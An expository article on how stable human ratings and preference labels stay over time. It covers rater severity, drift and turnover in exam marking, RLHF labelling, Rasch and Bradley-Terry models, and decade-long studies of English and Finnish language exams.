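# How Stable Human Ratings and Preference Labels Are When the Raters Change

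## What can change when people rate: severity, drift and turnover

A rater is anyone who judges work by scoring it on a scale or choosing between options, such as an examiner marking essays, an annotator scoring translations, or a labeller picking the better of two chatbot answers. Schools, researchers and AI companies use raters when work has no answer key, but raters' judgments can be unreliable. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) cites Francis Edgeworth's 1890 phrase for this problem, the "element of chance". *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) describes a 1912 study in which Starch and Elliott found that teachers gave widely varying marks to the same English script. Starch and Elliott then tested mathematics, where they expected less variation but found more.

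Comparisons like these measure raters at one point in time. Most rating work goes on for years, and in that time a rater's standards may shift, while some raters leave and others join.

If an exam answer passes one year and an answer that looks just as good fails two years later, the second answer may have been worse, the same examiner may have changed between the two, or a different examiner with different standards may have marked the second one. Giving raters the same answer twice rules out the first explanation, and Sir Philip Hartog's inquiry into British exams did this in the 1930s. According to *Chance of Pass*, a 1935 United Press Association news dispatch, 14 experienced examiners marked 15 school certificate scripts that had all received the same middling mark from the exam authority, and gave them more than 40 different marks. When the examiners marked the same scripts again after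 12 to 19 months, they changed their verdict of fail, pass or credit in 92 of 210 cases.

The same examiners judged the same scripts again, and 44% of the verdicts changed. Scripts that share a middling mark may all lie near a boundary, where a small change in the mark could change the verdict. The figure also doesn't show whether the examiners had become stricter. If 46 of the 92 changed verdicts went up and 46 went down, the examiners were inconsistent but their average standard stayed the same.

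### The terms

Severity is a rater's tendency to give lower scores than other raters would give the same work. The opposite is leniency. Eckes ranks severity as the most pervasive and damaging of the known rater effects, ahead of habits such as keeping to the middle of the scale or letting one general impression affect the score on every criterion. Margaret Wu, whose analysis of essay marking appeared in the same journal issue as Eckes's editorial, avoids the phrase "rater error" because a rater is harsh only in comparison with colleagues, and the one who differs most from the rest may be the best of them.

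Severity drift is a change in a rater's severity over time. Turnover is the replacement of some raters between two rounds of rating, and retention is the share of one round's raters who also rate in the next. A cohort is the group of people who rate during a given period.

Writers use "drift" in several ways. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, used "rater drift" only for a rater's progressive departure from shared criteria within one scoring session, and "scale instability" for differences in how raters applied the criteria from one session to another. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), writing for the US testing organisation ETS in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, apply "drift" to any change in scoring between two occasions, and their method works equally well if a computer program does the second scoring. This broad definition suits a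 testing organisation, which first needs to know whether this year's scores mean the same as last year's. It is less useful for deciding how to respond to a change, because retraining may return an examiner to an earlier standard, but a newcomer who was strict from the first day has no earlier standard to return to.

Consistency is how closely a rater's judgments follow a stable pattern, whatever the rater's severity. An examiner who takes one point too many off every essay is severe but perfectly consistent. Overlap is the share of items that more than one rater judges. Without overlap, a low average from one examiner could be due to a harsh examiner or weak essays.

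A group of raters can be stable in one respect and unstable in another. Its average severity may hold steady while half the members grow stricter and the other half more lenient. If every rater becomes stricter by the same amount over a year, scores fall but the raters' rank order from harshest to most lenient stays the same. A rater may also become erratic, too strict on one essay and too easy on the next, without changing either the average or the order. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), a study of writing examiners from 2002 to 2014, accordingly used one measure for severity and two others for consistency. An exam board that wants a comparable pass rate cares most about the group's average, but a student whose essay is marked by a single examiner is affected more by that examiner's severity and consistency.

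### Putting severity into a formula

The oldest theory of test scores writes an observed score as a true score plus an error. As Meadows and Billington explain, everything unwanted goes into that one error term, harsh markers and unlucky questions alike. The many-facet Rasch model, which the measurement researcher J. M. Linacre set out in 1989, gives the rater a term of their own:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = quality of the work − difficulty of the task − severity of the rater − difficulty of step k

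Pₖ is the probability that this rater gives this piece of work the score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next lower score. Their ratio is the odds of the higher score against the lower one. The natural logarithm of these odds is measured in logits, as are all four terms on the right. At 0 logits the two scores are equally likely. At 1 logit the odds are about 2.7 to 1, so when the rater gives one of these two scores, it is the higher one 73% of the time. At −1 logit, it is the higher one 27% of the time.

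Task difficulty accounts for essay topics on which high scores are hard to get. Step difficulty accounts for an uneven scale, on which moving from 2 to 3 may take a small improvement and moving from 4 to 5 a large one. If an essay has quality 1.0, the task has difficulty 0.2, the step has difficulty 0.5 and the rater has severity 0.3, subtracting the last three from the first gives 0, which means an even chance of the higher of the two adjacent scores. With a rater of severity 1.3, the result is −1. One extra logit of severity lowers the result exactly as much as one logit of lower quality would, so an analyst who has estimated the severity can add it back.

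"Quality" stands for whatever the raters are measuring. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses the same equation, with language models as the raters and the hatefulness of social media comments as the quality. In that paper, a severe rater has a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful.

Thomas Eckes analyzes an exam in full in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), with scoring criteria in place of tasks. Eighteen trained specialists rated essays by 307 people taking a test of German as a foreign language, on a four-level scale. The raters' severities ran from −2.24 to 2.40 logits, a spread of 4.64, which was almost a third of the spread among the test takers. On average, the harshest rater gave scores 1.23 levels lower than the most lenient would have given to comparable work. One test taker had a raw average of 4.33, which would have earned level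 4. Correcting for the severity of the raters involved raised it to 4.84, which rounds to level 5.

The same data show why agreement between raters is a poor guide. Two of the specialists gave the same level to 12 of the 20 essays they shared, one of the higher rates in the group, but they were also the two harshest raters. Another pair agreed on only 5 of 21 essays. On the other 16, the same person always gave the higher level, so most of their apparent disagreement was a steady difference in severity.

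Spreads in logits are not directly comparable between exams. Wu's 20 raters of university entrance essays ranged from −0.47 to 0.88 logits, a far narrower range than the German one, but the most severe and most lenient raters still differed by more than one point on a scale of 0 to 8.

Analysts measure a rater's consistency separately from severity. For every rating, they square the difference between the score the rater gave and the score the model predicts, then compare the result with the variation the model allows. The average of these comparisons, known as a fit statistic, is near 1 for a rater who behaves as predicted and above 1 for an erratic one. In the Council of Europe data, the harshest of the 18 raters had a value of 0.93 on the main version of this statistic, while a rater of nearly average severity had 1.30. Correcting for severity works well for the first rater but poorly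 for the second, because no single adjustment can remove erratic differences from the predicted scores. The language-testing scholar Tim McNamara, whom Eckes quotes, concluded in 1996 that training should aim for internal consistency and that boards should accept stable differences in severity and compensate for them.

The severity scale has no natural zero. Eckes set the average severity of the 18 raters to 0, which is the usual choice and harmless within one exam. But an analyst who does this separately for two years will find an average of 0 in both, however strict the second cohort was. Comparing severity across the years requires a link that puts both on the same scale. The link can be an anchor item, which many raters judge or which raters judge again later (exam boards call it a seeded item when they hide it among ordinary work). It can also be an anchor rater, who works in both rounds.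 Within a single round, ordinary overlap provides the link. In the German exam, one extra rater scored two essays from the pile of each of the 17 others, which was enough to connect all the raters.

### When part of the group leaves

When two rounds of ratings are on the same scale, a change in the group's average severity can be split into drift among the raters who stay and replacement of those who leave. Suppose six raters will stay and four will leave, and each group has an average severity of 0 logits. By the next round, the six have become stricter by 0.10 logits, and the four newcomers average 0.50.

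| | Share of the group | Average in round 1 | Average in round 2 | Contribution to the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who stay | 0.6 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 |
| Places that change hands | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Whole group | 1.0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

If a group of raters stays the same size, the change in its average severity equals the share who stay times their average drift, plus the share replaced times how much more severe newcomers are than leavers, on average. Here the average rises by 0.26 logits. A piece of work that had an even chance of getting the higher of two scores now gets it from an average rater about 44% of the time. Drift alone would have lowered this only to 48.5%.

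The gap in the second part of the rule depends on who leaves as well as who arrives. If the four leavers had been the lenient ones, averaging −0.30, and the six stayers had averaged 0.20, the group would still have started from 0. But the gap between the leavers and the same newcomers would have been 0.80, so replacement would have added 0.4 × 0.80, or 0.32. With the stayers' 0.06, the total change would have been 0.38. Replacement can also hide drift. If the newcomers in the original example had averaged −0.15, they would have contributed −0.06, exactly offsetting the stayers' 0.06, and a board that watched only the average would have missed the drift.

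Counting raters can mislead in paid annotation, where some people do far more of the work than others. If the four newcomers judge 70% of the items in the second round, the average severity across items is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.50, or 0.38. When each item goes to one rater, though, some answers are judged at a severity near 0.10 and others near 0.50, rather than at the average, and the people who wrote the answers can't tell which kind of rater they had.

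Using raters as anchors can hide their own drift. If the analyst assumes that the six stayers have not changed and treats them as a fixed reference, their drift of 0.10 disappears, the newcomers appear to be at 0.40, and the group's average appears to have risen by 0.16. Using old essays as anchors avoids this problem because the essays do not change, though raters may recognise them.

### Preference labels and reward models

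A preference label records which of two AI answers to the same prompt a person preferred. Developers use these labels to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes in three stages. First, developers train a language model on examples of prompts with good responses. Next, they have people compare answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher, with a penalty for changing the language model too much.

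In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants recruited through the online platform Prolific for $14 an hour saw a query with two responses side by side. They rated which they would rather receive on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Unusually, they judged answers to their own queries. Commercial labellers are mostly paid annotators, often contractors, who compare answers to prompts that other people wrote.

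The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A has a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being the preferred answer. The penalty for this prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the answer the person chose. It is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the reward model in many small steps to reduce the total penalty, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Adding 5 to every score would change no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

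The 73% matches the earlier figure because the two formulas are closely related. Rearranged, Bradley-Terry says that the log odds of preferring A equal r(A) − r(B), in logits. It has no term for the rater. This does no harm when labellers differ only in general severity, since a strict labeller marks down both answers and the difference stays the same. But if this year's labellers like long answers more than last year's did, the formula can only account for that change in taste through r, and the reward model will treat length as quality.

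Most pairs get one label from one person, in large part because of cost. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which measured preferences in text and audio, estimates that moderate reliability in audio takes three to four raters per item. That at least triples the annotation bill, and good reliability multiplies it by nine. A developer who can pay for 90,000 labels can cover 90,000 pairs once or 30,000 pairs three times, and the larger collection includes more kinds of prompt. Training a reward model also does not require a reliable label on each pair. It fits one scoring function to all the pairs together, so stray labels tend to average out as the data grow. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, this works only if the departures are independent of one another and centred on a stable preference. If a shift pushes many labels in the same direction, collecting more labels from the same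 people will not remove it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned with strain on labellers during the work, but they offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it and have not measured any labeller changing over time.

It is also uncertain how consistent one person's choices are. Ten participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden, and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases. They kept their preference 74% of the time when they had first called a response "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) look much more consistent. When they scored pairs of responses a second time, in reversed order, no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. The two results are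 compatible because a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" is a single point, but would have counted as a failure to choose the same side in the first, smaller study. A developer who collects only one label per pair cannot detect these changes.

Most preference datasets also lack the records needed to repeat the calculation for the ten raters. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, an outside analyst typically gets the prompt, the two answers and the label, often with the time it was made, but cannot count on identifiers for the raters. From the times, the analyst may find that labellers chose long answers more often in June than in January. To work out how much of that change came from people changing their minds and how much from people being replaced, the analyst would also need to know who made each label and have some pairs that people had judged in both months.

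## Drift among the same markers over days and months

Exam boards usually record who marked each script and when, so researchers can follow the same raters over time. Congdon and McQueen did this in *The stability of rater severity in large-scale assessment programs* (2000), using the scores that 16 raters gave to 8,285 elementary school students over seven rating days. They fitted the many-facet Rasch model to each day's scores separately to estimate each rater's severity on that day. Park (2011) reports in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* that they found significant differences in severity between raters and for the same rater on different days. This counts against estimating a rater's severity once and using that estimate to correct the scores from all seven days.

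A statistically significant change in a rater's severity may still be small, because smaller changes reach significance when there are more ratings. Suppose a rater makes 100 pass-or-fail judgments a day on work that has an even chance of passing. Each day's estimate of severity then has a standard error of 0.2 logits, and a change between two days must reach about 0.55 logits to be significant at the 5% level. With 2,500 judgments on each occasion, a change of 0.11 logits is significant, although an increase in severity of that size lowers the chance of passing only from 50% to 47%.

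Separate daily estimates can also miss a shift that all 16 raters share, unless something links the days' severity scales.

### During one round of marking

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, followed raters through five successive periods as they scored an essay for California's Golden State Examination. They estimated rater severity in each period with a model related to the Rasch model and found that raters drifted towards the mean, with harsh raters becoming more lenient and lenient raters becoming harsher. *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems* (Baird, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) reports that the subject was high school economics and that one team was significantly more severe than the others.

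During the scoring, Hoskens and Wilson also gave feedback to the table leaders, who interpreted it and reported to their raters. It is unclear whether the feedback caused the convergence, because the planned comparison with a control condition was unsuccessful. They suspected contamination among the table leaders. For instance, a leader who had learned from the feedback what strict scoring looks like could tell raters who were not supposed to receive it.

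The most extreme raters' severity estimates tend to move towards the mean even when no rater changes. Chance is part of why a rater looks harshest in the first period, so that rater's next estimate will tend to be nearer the average. This effect does not narrow the spread of the whole group, so a narrower spread is better evidence of real convergence than the movement of the most extreme raters.

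Wilson and Case (2000) estimated raters' severity every half day over two scoring occasions. Park reports that they could give feedback that made sense to the raters, but significant drift continued and the feedback helped some raters more than others.

In England, Pinot de Moira and colleagues studied raters of A-levels, the exams that most university applicants take at 18, and found that accuracy changed very little between the first and final samples of marking, as Baird, Meadows and colleagues report. *A review of literature on item level marker agreement* notes that the study covered A-level English. A-level raters attend a standardisation meeting and then mark for two to three weeks. Senior examiners worried about fatigue and believed that accuracy declined as the meeting receded and the deadline approached. *Marking consistency over time* (Pinot de Moira, Massey and colleagues, 2002)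 points out that supervisors under pressure concentrate on the raters who worry them most, so their late checks may contain too many poor markers.

*How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (2009) cites the same study as evidence that some examiners drift slightly in leniency or severity. This is compatible with the result above if accuracy means the size of the gap between a rater's mark and the correct one, in either direction, which is how Baird, Meadows and colleagues define it. A rater who gives two marks too many in the first week and two too few in the third is equally accurate in both weeks, but has become four marks stricter. The usual remedy for a harsh but consistent examiner is to add a fixed number of marks to everything that person has marked, which doesn't work when their severity drifts in this way.

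The usual checks on paper scripts may make marking look steadier than it is, because the senior examiner who re-marks a sample can see the first mark. Baird, Meadows and colleagues compared this method with a blind one for 567 A-level raters in 2003. In the blind check, raters marked scripts without seeing the correct mark, which the principal examiner had already set. For papers with detailed mark schemes, the median gap between the two marks was 1.4% of the maximum mark. The gap was 1.0% when supervisors re-marked work and could see the rater's mark. For papers that called for an overall judgment, the gaps were 2.7% in the blind check and 2.0% in the other. The two checks used different scripts, but the marks the supervisors saw had very likely influenced them.

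*Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) compared new raters, experienced raters and team leaders scoring an English essay. According to Palermo (2022) in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, the three groups were similarly accurate and their accuracy changed in similar ways over time, but individuals varied significantly from one time to another. Bringing in new raters therefore need not make a group less accurate, and promoting an experienced rater to team leader does not guarantee a steadier standard. Palermo cautions that the raters knew they were being monitored, and people may mark more carefully when they know someone is checking.

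### Over months and years

Researchers who followed raters for longer have reached apparently opposite conclusions. Lunz and O'Neill (1997) reviewed ten years of judging and, according to Pinot de Moira and colleagues, found that judges differed in leniency but that most kept to their own level throughout, despite retraining. If that is typical, a board can expect a harsh rater to stay harsh and can correct for it.

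Lunz and Stahl (1990) studied essays and oral examinations over three grading periods, and later writers describe their results differently. Pinot de Moira and colleagues call the judges' leniency reasonably consistent, with some variation between periods. Park cites the same work as evidence of significant instability in two of the three periods. Both descriptions may be fair, since a change can be statistically significant and still small compared with the permanent differences between judges.

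Park's review also covers Myford (1991), who found that raters' severity changed significantly over a month of rating dramatic performances, regardless of their expertise. McKinley and Boulet (2004) followed a clinical skills assessment for three months, adjusting for two other measures of the candidates' ability so that a run of weak candidates would not make a rater look strict. Even some raters who had seemed stable over days or weeks drifted significantly over the three months.

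How soon drift matters depends on how a board uses its severity estimates. In *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009) studied how long these estimates can be used to correct scores in the clinical skills part of the US medical licensing exam. According to Park's summary, the corrections worked within the same period or for one to two months, but after as little as five to six months they were ineffective and could make scores worse.

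An old correction can do harm because it may add an error that the rater no longer makes. Suppose raters' severities have the same variance, σ², in January and June, and the correlation between the two months is ρ. If the board leaves June's scores alone, differences in severity contribute an error variance of σ². If it corrects them with January's estimates, the remaining variance is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

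This is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8 the correction removes 60% of the variance, but at 0.3 it adds 40%. Errors in the January estimates mean the correlation must be higher still. In *Marker effects and examination reliability*, Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013) found no significant correlation between years in marker severity on AS-level psychology papers, so carrying corrections from one year to the next would have been risky there.

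### What drift does to scores

Park examined two large tests in which the same raters worked for long periods. The first was the essay in a teacher certification test, scored from 1 to 6 and given seven times, to between 3,326 and 10,659 people each time. Park analysed the 32 of its 45 raters who had worked on at least six of the seven administrations. The second was a high school writing test, scored from 1 to 4 and taken by between 9,169 and 17,924 candidates a month for a year. Park analysed the 18 of its 28 raters who had worked in at least six of those months. The results therefore describe raters who stayed, and they understate drift in the full group if erratic raters tend to leave or lose their jobs.

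Park's main model treats scoring as an act of perception. A rater forms an impression of an essay and compares it with a series of cut-offs, one between each pair of adjacent scores:

P(score of k or lower) = 1 / (1 + e^−(cₖ − dη))

Here η is the essay's true level, counted from 0, and cₖ is the rater's cut-off between scores k and k + 1. A rater who raises all the cut-offs becomes stricter. The rater's discrimination, d, is how well the rater tells good work from bad. When d is large, essays of adjacent levels make clearly different impressions on the rater. The usual many-facet Rasch model has no such term and assumes that all raters discriminate equally well.

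On the teacher test, some raters became stricter and others more lenient, but this model showed no significant overall trend in any cut-off. On the writing test, it showed significant but very small trends. The largest was 0.004 a month on a scale where adjacent levels are 0.33 apart, or about 13% of a level between January and December. The lower two cut-offs rose and the highest fell, so a 2 or a 3 became slightly harder to get and a 4 slightly easier.

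Park then simulated ten raters who scored 1,080 essays in pairs on a six-point scale, and calculated how often the model would assign an essay to its true level. When six raters became stricter by one unit, which was a quarter of the distance between levels for most of them, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.5%. It fell to 82.3% when the six became more lenient, and to 82.0% when nine raters changed, some becoming stricter and others more lenient. Doubling the raters' average discrimination from 2 to 4 had a much larger effect, raising accuracy from 61.9% to 84.3%. Park concluded that training should aim to improve discrimination, and that training focused on severity does little for accuracy.

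The comparison somewhat understates how much changes in severity matter. Doubling discrimination is a bigger change than moving the cut-offs by a quarter of a level. More importantly, Park refitted the model on the second occasion, so the model could estimate the new cut-offs and adjust for them. An exam that reports raters' scores unadjusted does not correct for these shifts.

The formula also gives the effect of the same shift on uncorrected scores. A rater with a discrimination of 4 and well-placed cut-offs gives a mid-scale essay the right score 76% of the time, with 12% of scores too low and 12% too high. If the rater becomes one unit stricter, 68% are right, 27% are too low and 5% are too high. A rater with a discrimination of 2 and equally well-placed cut-offs gets 46% right, with 27% too low and 27% too high. Lower discrimination still reduces accuracy more, but the shift in severity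 now reduces it by eight percentage points instead of two, and most of the errors give the candidate too low a score.

The results of Park's writing test did not match the simulations well. The raters' average discrimination, as estimated by the model, rose from 5.8 in January to 8.9 in December, but classification did not become more accurate. Two other models showed no rise in discrimination. Park could not fully explain the discrepancy, so the evidence for putting discrimination first comes mainly from simulated raters.

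### Why the studies disagree

Congdon and McQueen found changes within seven days, while Lunz and O'Neill found stability over ten years, so the length of the period cannot be the whole explanation. A rater whose severity moves up and down by 0.3 logits from day to day around a fixed level could produce both results, because a daily analysis will show instability while yearly averages will show almost none. Slow drift is hard to see within a week but adds up over months, which is consistent with the findings of McKinley and Boulet and of Harik and colleagues. Researchers who compare only two dates can't tell a slow trend from an unusual day.

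A rater can also seem to grow more severe because of how scripts are allocated, for example if those from strong schools come first and those from weak schools later. Random allocation prevents this within one round of marking, but it doesn't help when the candidates change between exam dates. Park simulated such a change by keeping the raters the same and raising the share of essays in the top two of four levels from 43% to 57%. The estimated cut-offs fell by about 0.4 units on average, as if the raters had become more lenient. The candidates in the real writing test changed in a similar way, with the second level the largest until May and the third afterwards, so some of the test's small monthly trends may come from the candidates.

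Hidden check answers with scores fixed in advance largely avoid the problem. Palermo used them to study 1,329 raters of short English answers in US school tests in spring 2017. The raters gave 644,670 scores to answers already scored by experts, with an average error of 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 2. The group's overall accuracy did not change over time, but individual raters' accuracy varied significantly from day to day.

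Such individual changes largely cancel in a big group. If 16 raters each shift by about 0.3 logits, independently and in random directions, the group's average typically moves by less than 0.08. With 1,000 raters it moves by about 0.01, though any one rater may still have shifted by 0.3.

Drift does not cancel out across raters when something pushes many of them in the same direction, as a supervisor can. In the A-level data of Baird, Meadows and colleagues, when accuracy was judged against the principal examiner's marks, teams accounted for 16% of the unexplained variation and individual raters within teams for only 6%. The researchers suggest that supervisors created their own scoring cultures during training. Palermo found relatively little variation between teams of US raters, perhaps because their training used standardised lessons, including scripted videos for remote raters.

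Even when a whole group of markers becomes stricter or more lenient, final results may barely change. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, by the scoring company Measurement Incorporated, describes a US school testing programme from 2016 to 2018. Mathematics scoring was relatively stable, scoring of short English answers became slightly stricter, and essay scoring became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on a student was less than one point on reporting scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. These totals draw on many answers, so a shift in scoring one of them has little effect, but it would count in full if a single essay decided the result.

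## Two national language exams followed for a decade as their raters changed

Studies of drift usually follow the raters who stay, so they do not show what happens when a large part of the group leaves. The most direct evidence on this comes from two national language exams, one in written English and one in spoken Finnish. Researchers followed each exam's raters for a decade or more as people joined, left and sometimes came back. The two sets of results are not fully independent, because the researcher Iasonas Lamprianou worked on both.

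### An English writing paper, 2002 to 2014

*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination*, by Lamprianou, Dina Tsagari and Nansia Kyriakou, covers the writing paper of a high-stakes national exam in English as a foreign language. Individual raters in the exam's large group were unstable in both severity and consistency. Predicting a rater's behaviour from one exam to the next was difficult but not impossible.

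As the group's membership changed from year to year, past data on the raters became less useful for prediction. The group's characteristics became more stable when raters stayed on. When few raters returned and many newcomers arrived, which Lamprianou and colleagues call a "cultural shock", the group became less stable and predictions got worse.

Some of this follows from arithmetic, since a board has no records for people who have never rated before. Suppose that the spread of severities is the same every year, and that ρ is the correlation between a returning rater's severity in one year and the next. The best guess for a returning rater is then ρ times last year's severity, counted from the group's average. If ρ is 0.6, a rater who was 0.8 logits stricter than average last year has a predicted severity of 0.48. For a newcomer the best guess is the average itself. If retention is r, everyone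 rates the same amount and the board corrects all scores with these guesses, it removes the following share of the error variance that comes from differences in severity:

rρ²

The table gives this share for three levels of retention and two values of ρ. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Retention | Returning raters' correlation 0.6 | Returning raters' correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 14% |
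| 60% | 22% | 10% |
| 30% | 11% | 5% |

If retention falls from 90% to 30% and ρ stays at 0.6, last year's records lose two thirds of their predictive value, even though the returning raters are as predictable as before. If so many newcomers also unsettle the returning raters, and ρ falls to 0.4, the share drops from 11% to 5%. Only this second loss would be an effect of the group on its members. To detect it, an analyst has to check whether the returning raters, taken separately, become less predictable in years with many newcomers. Lamprianou and colleagues state their conclusion for the community of raters as a whole, and both mechanisms would contribute to a result at that level.

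The group's average severity also moves more when retention is low. If raters' severities are independent of one another and vary with variance σ², the change in the average of n raters from one year to the next has the variance

2σ²(1 − rρ) / n

With 40 raters, a standard deviation of 0.5 logits and a correlation of 0.6, the average typically moves by 0.08 logits at 90% retention and only slightly more, 0.10, at 30%. If a cultural shock moved the average much more than this, it would need another cause, most likely that the newcomers resemble one another. For example, if 28 of the 40 raters are new and their training has made them 0.3 logits stricter than the people they replaced, the average rises by 0.21 even if the other 12 do not change.

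### Finland's speaking test, 2009 to 2019

Finland's National Certificates of Language Proficiency include a test of spoken Finnish that people take when they apply for jobs, study places or citizenship. *Arvioinnin epävarmuus ja sen vaikutukset arvioinnin laatuun suomen kielen puhumisen taidon testiarvioinnissa* (Honko and Neittaanmäki, 2023), a study of how uncertain the raters feel, describes how the test is rated. Raters need a qualification in Finnish and experience of teaching and assessing it. They complete an approved course and are expected to attend joint training before every rating session. At the intermediate level, a rater listens to a candidate's recordings and makes nine judgments on four tasks, choosing "below 3", "3" or "4" for each judgment.

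Honko and Neittaanmäki analysed one session, in autumn 2021, in which 27 of the raters (73%) volunteered to take part. They had between about one and 27 years of experience with the test. All 27 were acceptably consistent, with fit statistics between 0.82 and 1.28, but their severity ranged over 2.11 logits. If the strictest rater had a 50% chance of giving the higher of two adjacent levels, the most lenient would have an 89% chance. Raters who train together before every session can still differ this much, so any standard they share is loose.

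Two papers cover the test over the longer period, with data on 45 rating sessions, 104 raters and 59,899 examinees. Both combine the many-facet Rasch model with generalized linear mixed models. These are regressions that can give each rater a separate baseline, so raters can be compared with their own earlier behaviour as well as with one another. If a typical session had about 37 raters, as the one in 2021 did, most of the 104 were absent from any given session.

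In *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time*, Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024) examined major changes in the rating system, including a new lead examiner, a move between on-site and remote work, and changes in the group's membership. Raters as a group became somewhat more lenient over the period. The researchers concluded that the lead examiner, the mode of rating and training, and the rater community and its practices can all influence how people rate.

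The second paper, *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal* (Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou, 2024), found that raters became slightly more lenient as they gained experience, by an amount that depended on the kind of experience. Skipping sessions made a rater more likely to be inconsistent.

Experience could plausibly make raters of speech more lenient. Some raters in the 2021 session feared that long contact with learners made them understand poor speech too well. In Ahola's *Puhetta arvioinnista* (2016), based on interviews with 18 raters of the Finnish test, experienced raters seemed to take a more holistic view of language than they had in their first years. A rater who focuses on whether the message gets across may forgive errors that a new rater would count.

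The two findings about leniency are distinct, because individual raters can become more lenient without the group doing so. Suppose a tenth of the group is replaced each year, and every rater starts at a severity of 0.20 logits, becomes 0.04 logits more lenient each year and leaves after ten years. The group's average severity stays at 0.02 logits, because replacing the most lenient raters with strict beginners exactly offsets the growing leniency of those who stay. For the group to become more lenient over a decade, its average experience has to rise, newcomers have to start out more lenient than earlier newcomers did, or something has to make all raters more lenient at once.

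These possibilities are hard to separate, even with a decade of data. Suppose severity depends on a rater's years of experience, on the calendar year and on the year in which the rater started:

severity = a × experience + b × year + c × starting year

For a rater who never takes a break, experience is the year minus the starting year. Adding any number to a, subtracting it from b and adding it to c therefore leaves every predicted severity unchanged, so the data cannot show whether raters grow more lenient with experience or whether the whole programme is becoming more lenient while each intake starts stricter than the last. Breaks help because two people who joined on the same day will have done different amounts of rating if one of them skipped half the sessions. This is a good reason to distinguish between types of experience.

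The group's trend also depends on how the analyst links the sessions, because candidates can seem to have improved when the anchor raters have all become more lenient.

### Can a group have a standard of its own?

Lamprianou and colleagues describe raters as a community of practice, meaning people who learn a common way of working by doing the work together. The idea fits rating well because written criteria leave a lot open. A description of level 3 can't specify how many broken sentences a speaker may produce and still pass, so raters work that out from sample performances and from one another. When Honko and Neittaanmäki asked the 27 raters what made them feel certain, 12 named training, and six of those mentioned reaching agreement on the samples.

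On the strong version of this view, the shared understanding survives the loss of a few members because the others pass it on, but it breaks down when too many leave at once. Psychologists have tested the first claim in the laboratory. In the 1970s, MacNeil and Sherif had groups of four teenage boys sit in a dark room and estimate aloud how far a point of light moved (*Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*). The light was stationary, but a stationary light seems to move in the dark, and people who judge it together settle on a common range. After every 30 judgments, one experienced member left and a new one replaced him.

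Some groups began with three planted members, who were told to give estimates around 12 inches or around 18 inches. Ordinary participants replaced the plants one at a time, and the replacements continued through eight more "generations" with no plants. The other groups never had plants. The table shows the median estimate, in inches, in three of the eight generations without plants.

| Estimates the plants gave | Generation 1 | Generation 4 | Generation 8 |
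|---|---|---|---|
| No plants | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Around 12 inches | 11.2 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Around 18 inches | 16.5 | 7.7 | 6.0 |

By the fourth generation, nobody had ever heard a plant's estimates, if the longest-serving member always left first. Yet the groups that had started at 12 inches still gave estimates more than twice as high as those from groups without plants. In the groups without plants, estimates settled at around 4 to 5 inches and stayed there through complete changes of membership, so gradual turnover alone did not move the standard.

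The planted standards decayed, and the more extreme one decayed faster. An earlier experiment by Jacobs and Campbell (1961), which MacNeil and Sherif describe, suggests that this happens because each newcomer judges a little closer to the natural level than the people who taught them. In a third experiment, by Weick and Gilfillan (1971), groups inherited procedures for a number game. They replaced difficult procedures with easier ones by the fourth generation but kept easy ones throughout, even though other procedures would have worked just as well. If exam raters behave the same way, an unusually strict or complicated reading of the criteria will need constant reinforcement from a lead examiner, while a comfortable one may last for years whether or not it is right.

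The evidence is weaker for the second half of the claim, that a large intake breaks the standard. MacNeil and Sherif replaced only one member in four at a time and had just two groups in each condition. Jacobs and Campbell used groups of two to four people with one to three plants. The number of plants had little clear effect, which fits poorly with the idea that newcomers do damage when they outnumber existing members. But this result may not carry over, because the plants all gave estimates of 15 or 16 inches where people would naturally say about 4. MacNeil and Sherif considered that standard too extreme to last under any arrangement.

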